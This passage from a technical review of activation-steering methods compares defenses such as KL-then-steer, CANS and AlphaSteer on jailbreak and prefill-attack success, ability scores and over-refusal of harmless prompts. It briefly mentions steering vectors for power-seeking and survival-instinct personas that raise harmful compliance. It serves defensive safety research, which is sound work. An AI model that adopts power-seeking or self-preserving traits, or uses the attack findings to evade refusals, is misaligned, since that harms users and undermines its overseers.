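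How much KL-then-steer helps depends on which attack's success rate is used to match the steered models. At 74% prefill success, steering lowers the original model's MT-Bench score by 1.86 points, and KL-then-steer recovers 0.50 of them, or about a quarter. At 17.6–17.7% jailbreak success, the model trained with KL-then-steer scores 6.43 and the original scores 4.67, which is nearly a full recovery. But steering has very little effect on jailbreaks in this second comparison, lowering their success by less than three percentage points in either model. KL-then-steer seems to remove most of the damage from mild steering and much less of the damage from strong steering.

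Preference training alone did better than either. It reached the same MT-Bench score as KL-then-steer at k = −0.5, with lower success rates for both attacks, and took about 50 minutes. Half of its training data was the same set of answers used to derive the steering vector. Steering's remaining advantage is that operators can change the vector or its strength after deployment without retraining.

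The paper's headline result is a 44% reduction in jailbreaks from combining KL-then-steer with preference training, but its table shows jailbreak success falling from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of only a third. Preference training and steering without KL-then-steer reached 13.4%, so adding KL-then-steer did not reduce jailbreaks further, though it raised MT-Bench from 6.17 to 6.30. It may also have helped against the prefill attack, but the difference was two requests out of 50.

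Cautious system prompts reduced handwritten jailbreaks about as much as preference training did, but they had little effect on the prefill attack. Adding steering to such a prompt raised the MT-Bench score slightly, from 4.44 to 4.74 for the prompt in the table, but the score was still far below the original.

Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only when a classifier judged a request unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, passed every MT-Bench question as safe and flagged 70% of the attack benchmark. With this classifier, the original model steered at −0.5 kept its full MT-Bench score of 6.53, but jailbreak success was 20.0%, almost the same as without steering. The KL-then-steer model scored 6.63, with 19.2% jailbreak success. A second classifier, which uses less compute because it reads the model's own activations at layer 20, passed only 80% of MT-Bench questions. With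 it, the original model scored 6.43 and the KL-then-steer model 6.59, both with 19.6% jailbreak success. KL-then-steer therefore did better at the same jailbreak rate, though the effect of steering was again very weak.

The best evidence for the method comes from sycophancy, a behavior it wasn't built for. Stickland and colleagues steered the same model against sycophancy without training it further, using questions about common misconceptions in which the user suggests a random answer. At k = −1, the KL-then-steer model chose the suggested answer 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original. It was also right more often (41% against 37%) and scored higher on MT-Bench (6.61 against 6.45). Because it did better on all three measures, a difference in how strongly the two models were steered can't explain the result. Steering the original model with an added system prompt against sycophancy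 reduced its choice of the suggested answer to 18%, but only 32% of its answers were right.

All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. The approach also gives up part of what makes steering attractive, since someone must fine-tune the model before steering it. (Preventative steering adds vectors during fine-tuning too, but its purpose is to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait.)

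### Dividing a KL budget among neurons

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates the edit directly instead of fine-tuning. Its method, Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering, multiplies each neuron in the model's feedforward parts by its own coefficient, rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a feedforward part computes before writing its result to the stream. A coefficient of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. Let Δ_j be the change in neuron j's coefficient from 1, so that Δ_j = 0.2 makes the neuron 20% stronger.

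To estimate the benefit of an edit, Wu and colleagues sample answers from the unmodified model and mark the words that carry the behavior, such as "not ethical" in a refusal. The benefit is the increase in the log-probability of those words. For toxicity, they mark the toxic words and reverse the sign. For small changes, the benefit is

benefit ≈ Σ g_j Δ_j

where g_j is the rate at which the marked words become more likely as neuron j gets stronger. One backward pass per example gives this rate for all neurons at once.

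The cost is the KL divergence between the original and edited models on neutral text. With no edit it is zero, which is also the lowest value KL can take, so its slope there must be zero as well. The first term that matters is therefore quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ Σ_j Σ_k F_jk Δ_j Δ_k

F is the Fisher matrix. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues give the model passages from Wikipedia and sample four continuations of each, up to 64 tokens long. F_jk is the average of s_j s_k over these continuations, where s_j is the rate at which a continuation's log-probability changes with neuron j. The models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the full matrix is too large to store. They therefore keep only its diagonal, F_j = average of s_j², and the penalty becomes ½ Σ F_j Δ_j².

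The task is now to get the most benefit for a cost of at most ε. A slightly larger Δ_j adds benefit at the rate g_j and cost at the rate F_j Δ_j. If the ratio of these rates were higher for one neuron than for another, moving some of the budget to the first neuron would increase the benefit at no extra cost. At the best solution, then, the ratio is the same for all neurons, which means Δ_j = c · g_j/F_j for some constant c. Putting this into the budget gives

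½ c² Σ (g_j²/F_j) = ε, so c = √(2ε / Σ (g_j²/F_j))

Wu and colleagues prove that this solution is the only optimum.

Suppose two neurons help the target behavior equally, g = (1, 1), but disturb neutral text unequally, F = (1, 4), and the budget is 0.1. The sum of g²/F is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so c = √(0.2/1.25) = 0.4. The first neuron therefore changes by 0.4/1 = 0.4 and the second by 0.4/4 = 0.1.

| Changes | Benefit | Cost |
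|---|---|---|
| Calculated, (0.4, 0.1) | 0.5 | ½(0.16 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.1 |
| Equal, same cost, (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | ½(0.04 + 4 × 0.04) = 0.1 |
| Equal, same benefit, (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | ½(0.0625 + 4 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.156 |

The last row is the matched-strength comparison: with equal scaling, the same benefit costs 56% more.

Some neurons have an F_j close to zero, and the formula would change them enormously, so Wu and colleagues add a constant to every F_j. For refusals and toxicity, they also keep all coefficients between 0.25 and 1.75. They then build the coefficients into the model's weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

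Keeping only the diagonal assumes that neurons don't reinforce each other's side effects. If n neurons disturb the output in exactly the same way and all change equally, the true KL divergence is n times the diagonal estimate. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem when Wu and colleagues halved the activations of 8,000 neurons together, since nearly all the KL predictions were within 20% of the measured values.

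They compared CANS with several other methods on three tasks: refusing harmful requests, avoiding toxic text and avoiding false answers. They measured ability as the average score on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks) and IFEval (which checks whether answers follow precise instructions). In each cell below, the first number is the rate of unwanted behavior and the second is average ability, both in percent. "Gradient only" is a simpler version of CANS that picks the neurons with the largest g_j and scales them all equally, without penalizing changes in the model's output on neutral prompts.

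| Task and model | Unmodified | Fine-tuning | Difference-in-means | Gradient only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 2.8 / 65.1 | 14.8 / 60.2 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 8.0 / 74.1 | 14.0 / 65.1 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxic text, Llama-2-7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.8 / 34.6 | 34.5 / 35.4 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
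| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 4.5 / 73.9 | 19.5 / 75.0 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 12.0 / 71.5 | 14.8 / 70.6 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| False answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 28.8 / 73.5 | 31.0 / 75.0 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

These numbers are impressive, but most of the comparisons are not at matched strength. Each steering method appears at the setting with the lowest rate of unwanted behavior, regardless of the effect on ability. AurA, which is not in the table, weakens neurons that are more active on unwanted text. It reduced harmful compliance on Llama-3-8B to zero, but average ability fell to 12.3%, so the model was probably too damaged to comply with anything. On the same model, the difference-in-means vector lowered ability by 8.6 points without reducing harmful compliance at all, so that row can't show how much a working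 vector would reduce ability. Wu and colleagues stopped fine-tuning once the model's ability or its rate of unwanted behavior fell below that of CANS, so the table may not show the best result fine-tuning could achieve.

The comparison with the gradient-only version is much fairer. On harmful requests, the two versions have almost the same success rate: five requests against four out of 400 on Llama-3-8B, and six against seven on Qwen3-4B. The gradient-only version lost 8.6 points of ability on Llama-3-8B and 2.9 on Qwen3-4B, while CANS lost 3.6 and 1.1. Each ability test has about 550 questions, which gives the average a standard error of roughly one point, so the gap is clear on Llama-3-8B but less certain on Qwen3-4B. CANS differs from the gradient-only version in both its KL cost and its use of a separate coefficient for each neuron, and either could explain the gap. Testing a version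 with individual coefficients based on g_j alone would separate the two explanations.

CANS also requires marking the words that express the behavior. This works well for refusals and insults but less reliably for truthfulness, and on Qwen3-4B CANS barely reduced false answers. The three ability tests don't measure whether a model steered toward refusal starts refusing harmless requests.

### Correcting a vector with prompts to preserve

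CANS uses the KL penalty to set multipliers. The clearest use of such a constraint to improve an ordinary steering vector comes from Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. They start from difference-in-means vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, all of which made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They then look for a single direction r to remove from the vector v:

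v* = v − (r · v) r

An optimizer finds r using three sets of prompts. On harmful prompts, it minimizes the drop in refusals relative to the unsteered model. On prompts about the target behavior, the output under v* must stay within a set KL divergence of the output under v, which preserves the target effect. On harmless prompts, the steered model must not be more likely to refuse than the unsteered model.

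Balancing three goals usually means choosing weights by trial and error. Li and Kasneci let the weights adjust themselves. After each step, the weight λ on a constraint changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(loss − limit))

While the vector violates a constraint, that constraint's weight keeps growing, which pushes the optimizer to satisfy it. Once the vector satisfies the constraint, the weight shrinks and the optimizer can work on refusals again.

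Across seven attack scenarios, including three kinds of attack that the optimizer had not seen, the average success rates were as follows.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

Because the target behavior is constrained, this is close to a comparison at matched strength, and the reduction is large in all three models. Removing a refusal direction known from earlier work helped much less, leaving success rates of 33.6%, 18.8% and 10.8%.

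However, Li and Kasneci's constraint on harmless prompts covers only a short list of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot", so the vector could make arithmetic worse or answers shorter without violating it. They chose this deliberately, because a penalty on all words could also suppress the steering effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vector also had the welcome side effect of making the model safer than it was before steering, rather than only preserving its safety.

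*OPIUM* (2026) describes a more general version, which trains a vector to reproduce the original steering effect on one set of prompts and the unsteered model's behavior on another. It makes the comparison at a later layer instead of at the output, so it penalizes internal changes even if they would not affect the next token.

Entesari and colleagues use a Fisher penalty similar to the one in CANS, but to limit damage to the steered answer itself. They optimize a new set of vectors for each prompt, using a reward model or other evaluator to score sampled answers, and penalize drift from the unsteered model on that prompt. The method needs no neutral prompts because the vectors are never used on any other prompt. In six of seven combinations of model and task, it found answers with the highest average reward, while diversity and coherence stayed close to those from sampling many answers and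 keeping the best. They also prove bounds on the error of the quadratic approximation, but these guarantee little when the edit is large, which is when a penalty matters most.

### Capping the strength

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) use KL only to set the steering strength. They wanted to shorten the long solutions that reasoning models write before answering. Their vector is the average difference in activations between 50 concise solutions and 50 wordy ones, and they add it at every generated token.

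The cap comes from a bound on how far the token scores can move. Let a be the rate at which the scores change as the strength γ increases from zero, and let L limit how quickly that rate itself can change. The scores then move by at most aγ + ½Lγ². Azizi and colleagues show that KL is at most a quarter of the squared movement:

KL ≤ ¼ (aγ + ½Lγ²)²

They set a limit of 0.001 per token and solve for γ, using an approximation with a safety margin. If L is close to zero, γ = 2√0.001/a ≈ 0.063/a, so a vector with twice the influence on the output gets half the strength.

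A KL limit of 0.001 per token adds up over a long answer. The 7B model's unsteered solutions to MATH500, a set of competition problems, averaged about 4,000 tokens, so the limit allows a total divergence of about 4. The guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests, because Azizi and colleagues estimate a as the median over 50 activations, and the true value is higher for half of them.

| Model | Test | Accuracy before → after (%) | Tokens before → after |
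|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8 → 89.0 | 3,984 → 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6 → 88.6 | 1,080 → 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 89.2 → 89.2 | 3,554 → 2,353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 89.1 → 89.3 | 2,610 → 850 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 4,508 → 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5 → 96.4 | 1,530 → 830 |

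Azizi and colleagues also tried a range of strengths on MATH500 with the 7B model. Accuracy began to fall near the calculated value of 0.275 and had dropped significantly at 0.5, so in this case the formula found a good setting without a search. But they both calibrated and tested the cap on mathematics problems. They used no neutral prompts, so the results don't show whether the vector would harm conversation or code. A vector made from one of the two tests worked almost as well on the other, but both consist of mathematics.

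### Does low KL mean retained ability?

All of these methods assume that a model whose output barely changes on the chosen prompts has kept its abilities in general. Wu and colleagues tested this by doubling the activations of different groups of 8,000 neurons in Llama-3-8B. Groups that produced a larger KL on Wikipedia text also caused larger losses on the ability tests. They got similar results from CANS when they replaced Wikipedia with a set of instructions, so the choice of neutral text may not matter much for broad ability.

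However, steering still worked on jailbreaks after KL-then-steer training, which is evidence that low KL on ordinary requests doesn't fully carry over to them. It may also not carry over to other inputs missing from the training set, such as requests in a rare language or very long documents. The method works only if the penalty's effect extends to everything except the target, and nobody can check that in advance.

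Average KL can also hide an important change. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports KL token by token for Gemma-7B-it, steered toward compliance or toward writing in JSON. In both cases, KL was highest on the first few tokens of the answer and then leveled off. Those first tokens often determine whether the model refuses. Suppose KL is 0.8 on each of the first two tokens and 0.005 on each of the next 62. The average is only 0.03, yet the model may have switched from refusing to complying. Wu and colleagues' Wikipedia passages would not reveal this problem, because the continuation of an encyclopedia article never includes the start of a chat answer.

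Low KL is probably good evidence that steering has preserved the abilities the neutral prompts exercise, but weak evidence about anything else. The practical remedy is to include prompts for each behavior that must be preserved, as Li and Kasneci did with harmful requests. Someone then has to think of those behaviors first, which is some of the problem that output penalties were supposed to avoid.

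### Is a penalty necessary?

Alternatively, optimizing a vector for the right goal may already avoid most of the damage. Yang and colleagues found that methods that train a vector generally had a better trade-off between effect and side effects than methods that compute one from activations. They suggest that the training signal itself may be the reason.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, provide the most cited example of a trained vector without a neutral-prompt penalty. Their method, bi-directional preference optimization, starts with a question, an answer r⁺ that shows the target behavior and an answer r⁻ that shows the opposite. It adjusts v to minimize

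−log σ( dβ [ log(p_dv(r⁺)/p(r⁺)) − log(p_dv(r⁻)/p(r⁻)) ] )

Here p is the original model's probability for an answer, p_dv is the probability with dv added, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The sign d is randomly set to +1 or −1, so the vector must promote the behavior when added and suppress it when subtracted. The constant β limits how far the model drifts from the original, but only on these question-and-answer pairs.

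Llama-2-7b-chat scored between 0.454 and 0.460 on MMLU with four such vectors for personas, including power-seeking and survival instinct, compared with 0.459 unsteered. The test had 1,710 questions, so the standard error is about 0.012 and none of these differences is statistically significant.

This result doesn't show that a penalty is unnecessary. Cao and colleagues ran MMLU only at strengths of +1 and −1, where some of the vectors had little effect. At +1, the score for one persona, a willingness to be made less helpful and honest, rose from 1.5 to 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the score for power-seeking rose from 1.67 to 2.38. They showed stronger steering at ±2 but didn't report MMLU scores at those strengths. They also didn't run MMLU on vectors from other methods. Panickssery and colleagues had already found no significant loss on a simplified MMLU with plain difference-in-means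 vectors, so the score may be stable because the test is insensitive.

A better test would train the same vector with and without a penalty and compare the damage when both versions have the same effect on the target behavior. The gradient-only version of CANS comes closest to this test, and its larger losses suggest that the penalty helps. *The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a less successful attempt, in which a model was trained to reproduce a steering edit that shortens its reasoning, with a penalty on internal changes outside the intended direction. At a penalty weight of 16, the model moved only half a percent as far in the intended direction as it did without the penalty. The side effects disappeared along with the edit, and the paper calls the result uninformative.

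Any penalty of this kind weakens the target effect somewhat in exchange for less change elsewhere, and the chosen weight or budget determines by how much. Null-space methods such as AlphaSteer try to avoid this tradeoff by building an edit that is close to zero on ordinary activations.

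## Leaving ordinary inputs untouched with null-space projection

An output penalty discourages damage but doesn't rule it out. A fixed steering vector can't rule it out either, because it changes every activation it is added to. Steering can leave ordinary inputs alone only if the added vector depends on the input and is zero for ordinary ones. The later layers then receive the same activations as they would without steering, so the output stays the same at any steering strength, and there is no penalty weight to choose.

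Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, applied this idea to refusing harmful requests. Their method, also called AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that multiplies the activation:

h → h + kΔh

The matrix must make Δh zero on neutral prompts and equal to a refusal vector r on harmful ones. The vector r is the mean activation on harmful prompts the model refused minus the mean activation on harmful prompts it answered.

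### Building the matrix

The first requirement restricts Δ to the null space of the neutral activations. Sheng and colleagues record the activation h at the last token of each neutral prompt. A direction u is in the null space if u · h = 0 for every recorded h. If every row of Δ is in the null space, Δh is zero on all the sampled prompts.

To find these directions, they use the second-moment matrix M, the average of hhᵀ over the neutral prompts. (They use the sum instead of the average, which gives the same directions.) For any direction u of length 1,

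uᵀMu = average of (u · h)²

so this quantity is zero only if no sampled activation has any component along u. The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. Decompose M into UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), and the diagonal of Λ holds their eigenvalues, which measure how much the neutral activations use each direction.
2. Collect the directions with an eigenvalue of zero in a matrix Û, and compute P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P removes everything along the directions that neutral prompts use and keeps the rest.
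3. Write Δ = Δ̃P. Now Δh is zero on the sampled neutral prompts whatever Δ̃ is, because P has already reduced h to zero.
4. Choose Δ̃ by regression on the activations H_m of harmful prompts, minimizing ‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖².

Each column of R is a copy of r, so the first term rewards mapping every harmful activation to the refusal vector. The second term keeps the matrix small to limit overfitting. The problem has an exact solution. With X = PH_m, and ⁺ for the pseudoinverse, it is

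Δ̃ = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + αP)⁺

For Llama-3.1-8B the whole procedure took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning the model to refuse on the same amount of data.

Because all the columns of R are the same, Δh reduces to (w · h)r, where w is a fixed list of numbers. AlphaSteer therefore adds the same refusal vector r for every prompt, scaled by the score w · h, which is zero on the sampled neutral prompts.

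### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and two neutral prompts have the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8). Both lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The second-moment matrix has rows (22.5, 30) and (30, 40). Its eigenvalues are 62.5 for the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), which spans the null space. The projection P onto the null space therefore has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36).

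A harmful prompt has the activation (5, 0), and the refusal vector r is (0, 4). Multiplying (5, 0) by P gives (3.2, −2.4), which is 4 units along the null direction. If α is zero, the regression maps those 4 units to r, so w = (0.8, −0.6)/4 = (0.2, −0.15).

| Prompt | Activation | Score w · h | Added vector at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled neutral prompt | (3, 4) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Sampled harmful prompt | (5, 0) | 1 | (0, 4) |
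| New neutral prompt | (4, 3) | 0.35 | (0, 1.4) |
| New harmful prompt that resembles the neutral ones | (6, 7) | 0.15 | (0, 0.6) |

The guarantee holds exactly for the sampled neutral prompts, but the new neutral prompt receives about a third of the refusal vector, more than the new harmful one does. Raising k increases both amounts. The method therefore works better when new ordinary inputs closely follow the directions of the sampled ones.

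### AlphaSteer against jailbreaks

Sheng and colleagues sampled about 14,000 neutral prompts, mostly everyday instructions but including 900 mathematics problems. They fitted the regression on 2,000 harmful prompts. For testing, they applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions, including role-play, encoded text and automatically optimized wording. None of the seven kinds appeared in the training data.

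Utility is the average of four scores: the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answers (XSTest), the quality of its answers to general instructions (AlpacaEval), and its accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of jailbreaks refused and the second is utility. A few average refusal rates in the paper don't match its rates for individual attacks, so the table shows averages of the individual rates.

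| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.4 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77.0 / 64.0 | 47.1 / 63.9 | 29.9 / 53.4 |
| Surgical | 82.9 / 59.3 | 80.3 / 53.5 | 34.3 / 59.2 |
| CAST | 83.1 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| Circuit Breaker | 84.4 / 43.6 | 86.6 / 33.9 | 70.1 / 58.4 |
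| AlphaSteer | 92.7 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.1 / 62.4 |

Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical adjust the refusal vector but still apply it to every input. CAST steers only the inputs that a similarity test flags as harmful, but here the test flagged the mathematics problems. Circuit Breaker trains a small set of added weights to disrupt harmful activations.

AlphaSteer refused more jailbreaks than any of the four competing methods on all three models, while utility fell by at most 1.7 points. Sheng and colleagues also plotted utility against the refusal rate over a range of steering strengths. AlphaSteer's utility stayed nearly level as refusals increased, while that of Jailbreak Antidote, Surgical and the plain refusal vector fell, so its advantage doesn't come from a favorable choice of strength.

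The tests of ordinary ability were small, though. Only 100 questions each came from MATH500 and GSM8K, so a change of a few points on either means little. On XSTest, which is closest to the target behavior, the share of questions answered fell on every model, by 1.2, 1.6 and 2.8 points.

### How many directions to protect

Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have only 4,096 dimensions, so the 14,000 activations from neutral prompts will normally have some component in every direction. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, and the true null space is empty. But the eigenvalues fall steeply, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest ones as zero. The setting p is the share of directions they treat this way, usually 0.6, which leaves about 2,458 directions for steering and protects the other 1,638.

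A larger p lets the regression use more directions to distinguish harmful prompts and produce the refusal vector, but protects fewer of the directions that ordinary prompts use. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| p | Jailbreaks refused (%) | XSTest questions answered (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.9 | 92.8 | 67.4 |
| 0.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 67.3 |
| 0.6 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 67.3 |
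| 0.9 | 97.9 | 88.4 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 98.9 | 78.0 | 42.1 |

The choice of p hardly matters between 0.3 and 0.6, but beyond that range it involves a trade-off between steering effect and damage. It plays much the same role as a penalty weight on changes to neutral prompts, which AlphaSteer lacks.

Sheng and colleagues checked whether the sampled prompts represent ordinary inputs in general by measuring how much of a benchmark prompt's activation lies in the protected directions. The share was between 95.9% and 99.3% of the squared length, depending on the layer. The size of the edit depends on length rather than squared length, and at 95.9% the unprotected part is still about 20% as long as the whole activation. Whether this part does harm depends on how closely it resembles the unprotected part of harmful activations, since only that resemblance affects the score w · h.

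Protection extends somewhat beyond the topics sampled in the neutral prompts. Removing all mathematics from those prompts lowered the average protected share of mathematics activations from 97% to 92%. Accuracy changed little on most tests, and the largest drop was from 95% to 91%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K.

Using fewer prompts did far more damage. With 3,000 neutral prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and it answered only 58% of the XSTest questions instead of 91%. With 1,000 prompts, utility was even lower, although the model refused nearly every jailbreak. The activations of 1,000 prompts span at most 1,000 directions, so at least 3,096 eigenvalues were exactly zero, more than the 2,458 that p = 0.6 requires. The null space was therefore exact, and steering left the activations of those prompts unchanged. That guarantee did not extend to other ordinary prompts,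 on which steering still did serious damage.

A second gap is that the calculation uses only the last token of each prompt, so it guarantees nothing about the tokens of a long answer if the edit applies to them too. The benchmark scores suggest that this wasn't a serious problem for short mathematical solutions, but Sheng and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write much longer ones.

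### Extension to vision-language models

Models that accept images can also be attacked through small changes to an image that make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts AlphaSteer to defend against these attacks. The adapted method, NullSteer, takes its neutral activations from harmless image-text pairs. It also estimates harmful directions V by masking the most influential parts of an attack image and measuring how the activation changes.

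The regression then has an extra term, β‖Δ̃PH_m − V‖², meant to suppress those directions. But as written, minimizing this term pushes the edit toward matching V rather than opposing it, and the published formula for Δ̃ doesn't minimize the stated objective. This may matter little in practice, since leaving out the term raised the jailbreak success rate on MiniGPT-4 only from 7.3% to 8.4%.

Zhu and colleagues compared NullSteer with ASTRA, an earlier steering defense for these models that has no null-space constraint. The first two columns below show results under the strongest attack. MM-Vet and MMBench test general ability with images.

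| Model and method | Toxicity (%) | Jailbreak success (%) | MM-Vet | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, unsteered | 52.1 | 53.6 | 19.4 | 35.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, ASTRA | 4.5 | 9.1 | 20.6 | 35.8 |
| MiniGPT-4, NullSteer | 2.9 | 7.3 | 21.1 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, unsteered | 85.4 | 53.6 | 32.6 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, ASTRA | 25.1 | 12.4 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, NullSteer | 22.4 | 10.3 | 31.2 | 73.6 |
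| Qwen2-VL, unsteered | 53.4 | 76.4 | 49.1 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, ASTRA | 0.07 | 15.5 | 48.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, NullSteer | 0.05 | 13.3 | 49.0 | 78.8 |

NullSteer was slightly better than ASTRA on every measure, but ASTRA preserved general ability almost as well, so there was little damage for a null-space constraint to prevent on these benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues also found that utility stopped improving once they used about eight neutral activations. Eight activations can protect at most eight directions out of several thousand. AlphaSteer lost much of its utility even with 3,000 prompts, so eight are unlikely to cover the ordinary inputs of a vision-language model. More probably, the edit was mild on ordinary inputs for some other reason, or the benchmarks missed the damage.

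### Ordinary prompts that resemble harmful ones

If the guarantee covers only inputs like the sampled ones, it should be weakest for harmless prompts that look harmful. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer on such prompts. For each model, they started from 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. They wrote 19 variants of each, which the steered model should refuse, and 10 harmless neighbors, which it should answer. Five kept the structure of the original request, and five reused its alarming words.

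In the table, the first number in each cell is for AlphaSteer and the second is for a refusal vector added to every input. Without steering, the models answered 97–99% of the harmless neighbors.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbors answered (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5 / 95.6 | 94.2 / 66.8 | −4.9 / −20.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 / 89.9 | 95.8 / 63.2 | −10.3 / −21.6 |
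| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 / 88.4 | 73.8 / 47.8 | −2.5 / −6.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 65.8 / 87.1 | 94.8 / 28.4 | −10.2 / −17.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 79.7 / 62.5 | 74.8 / 94.5 | – |

The best comparison is on Llama-3.1-8B, where the two methods refused almost the same share of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer answered 26 percentage points more of the harmless neighbors, and its MMLU score fell less than half as much. On Qwen2.5-3B, it refused three points fewer of the harmful prompts and answered 27 points more of the harmless ones. Making the edit depend on the input clearly reduces damage but is far from eliminating it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the steered model still refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbors, mostly those that shared the structure of a harmful request. The score w · h apparently reflected the form of the requests as well as their content.

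The MMLU losses are harder to reconcile with the results of Sheng and colleagues. One possible reason is that each MMLU prompt contained five worked examples before the question, which made it unlike the everyday instructions that supplied the neutral activations. Another is that Canesse and colleagues steered the middle half of the layers in every model, while Sheng and colleagues chose the layers where harmful and neutral prompts were easiest to separate. Better tuning might have recovered some of the loss.

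AlphaSteer did less well when data was scarce. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) used it to reduce toxic text, with only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They limited every method to a 5% rise in perplexity and a 3% fall in MMLU, then compared the toxicity that remained. AlphaSteer left lower toxicity than a plain difference-in-means vector on Qwen2.5-1.5B (11.4% against 13.7%), but higher toxicity on Gemma-2-2B (6.9% against 4.5%) and Qwen2.5-7B (16.3% against 14.2%).

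The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the matrix has d² entries for an activation of length d. But the exact solution always reduces to the refusal vector and one list of weights, so the number of entries overstates the risk of overfitting. The shortage of neutral examples seems a more likely cause, since 32 sentences can protect at most 32 directions.

### Traits wanted on every input

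Null-space steering suits a target behavior that is tied to one recognizable kind of input. Refusal is a good example, because most requests aren't harmful and should get the usual answer. Sycophancy might also qualify if the model shows it mainly when a user states an opinion. The neutral prompts would then be those in which the user states no opinion.

Null-space projection does not suit a trait that someone wants in every answer, such as brevity or warmth, because the prompts to steer are then the same as the prompts to leave alone. P reduces the activations from these prompts to zero, so the regression can only produce zero steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues state that their own method assumes the inputs that show the unwanted behavior are separate from those to be preserved.

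The method can still protect exceptions to a general trait. An operator who wants a model to converse warmly but write code as before could use programming prompts as the neutral set and conversations in place of the harmful prompts. Programming prompts phrased like conversation would probably be the hardest to protect, as harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones were for refusal.

For a trait with no exceptions, we can only apply P to the steering vector, adding Pv instead of v. This still changes the activations on every input, but only along directions that ordinary activations rarely use. This loses the guarantee, because later layers may respond to a change in those directions. The projection may also remove the steering effect, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports for a similar projection that prevents steering from changing the model's attention.

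## Moving the vector away from directions that ordinary tasks use

Null-space projection allows an edit to use some directions and rules out the rest. For a trait that someone wants in every answer, allowing every direction but penalizing changes along some of them more heavily may work better. This helps only if the damage comes from overlap between the steering vector and the directions that ordinary tasks use.

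Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, even for a vector that contains only the intended concept. Suppose such a vector v has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction the model uses for quantities. Adding 10v then shifts every activation by 1 along that direction.

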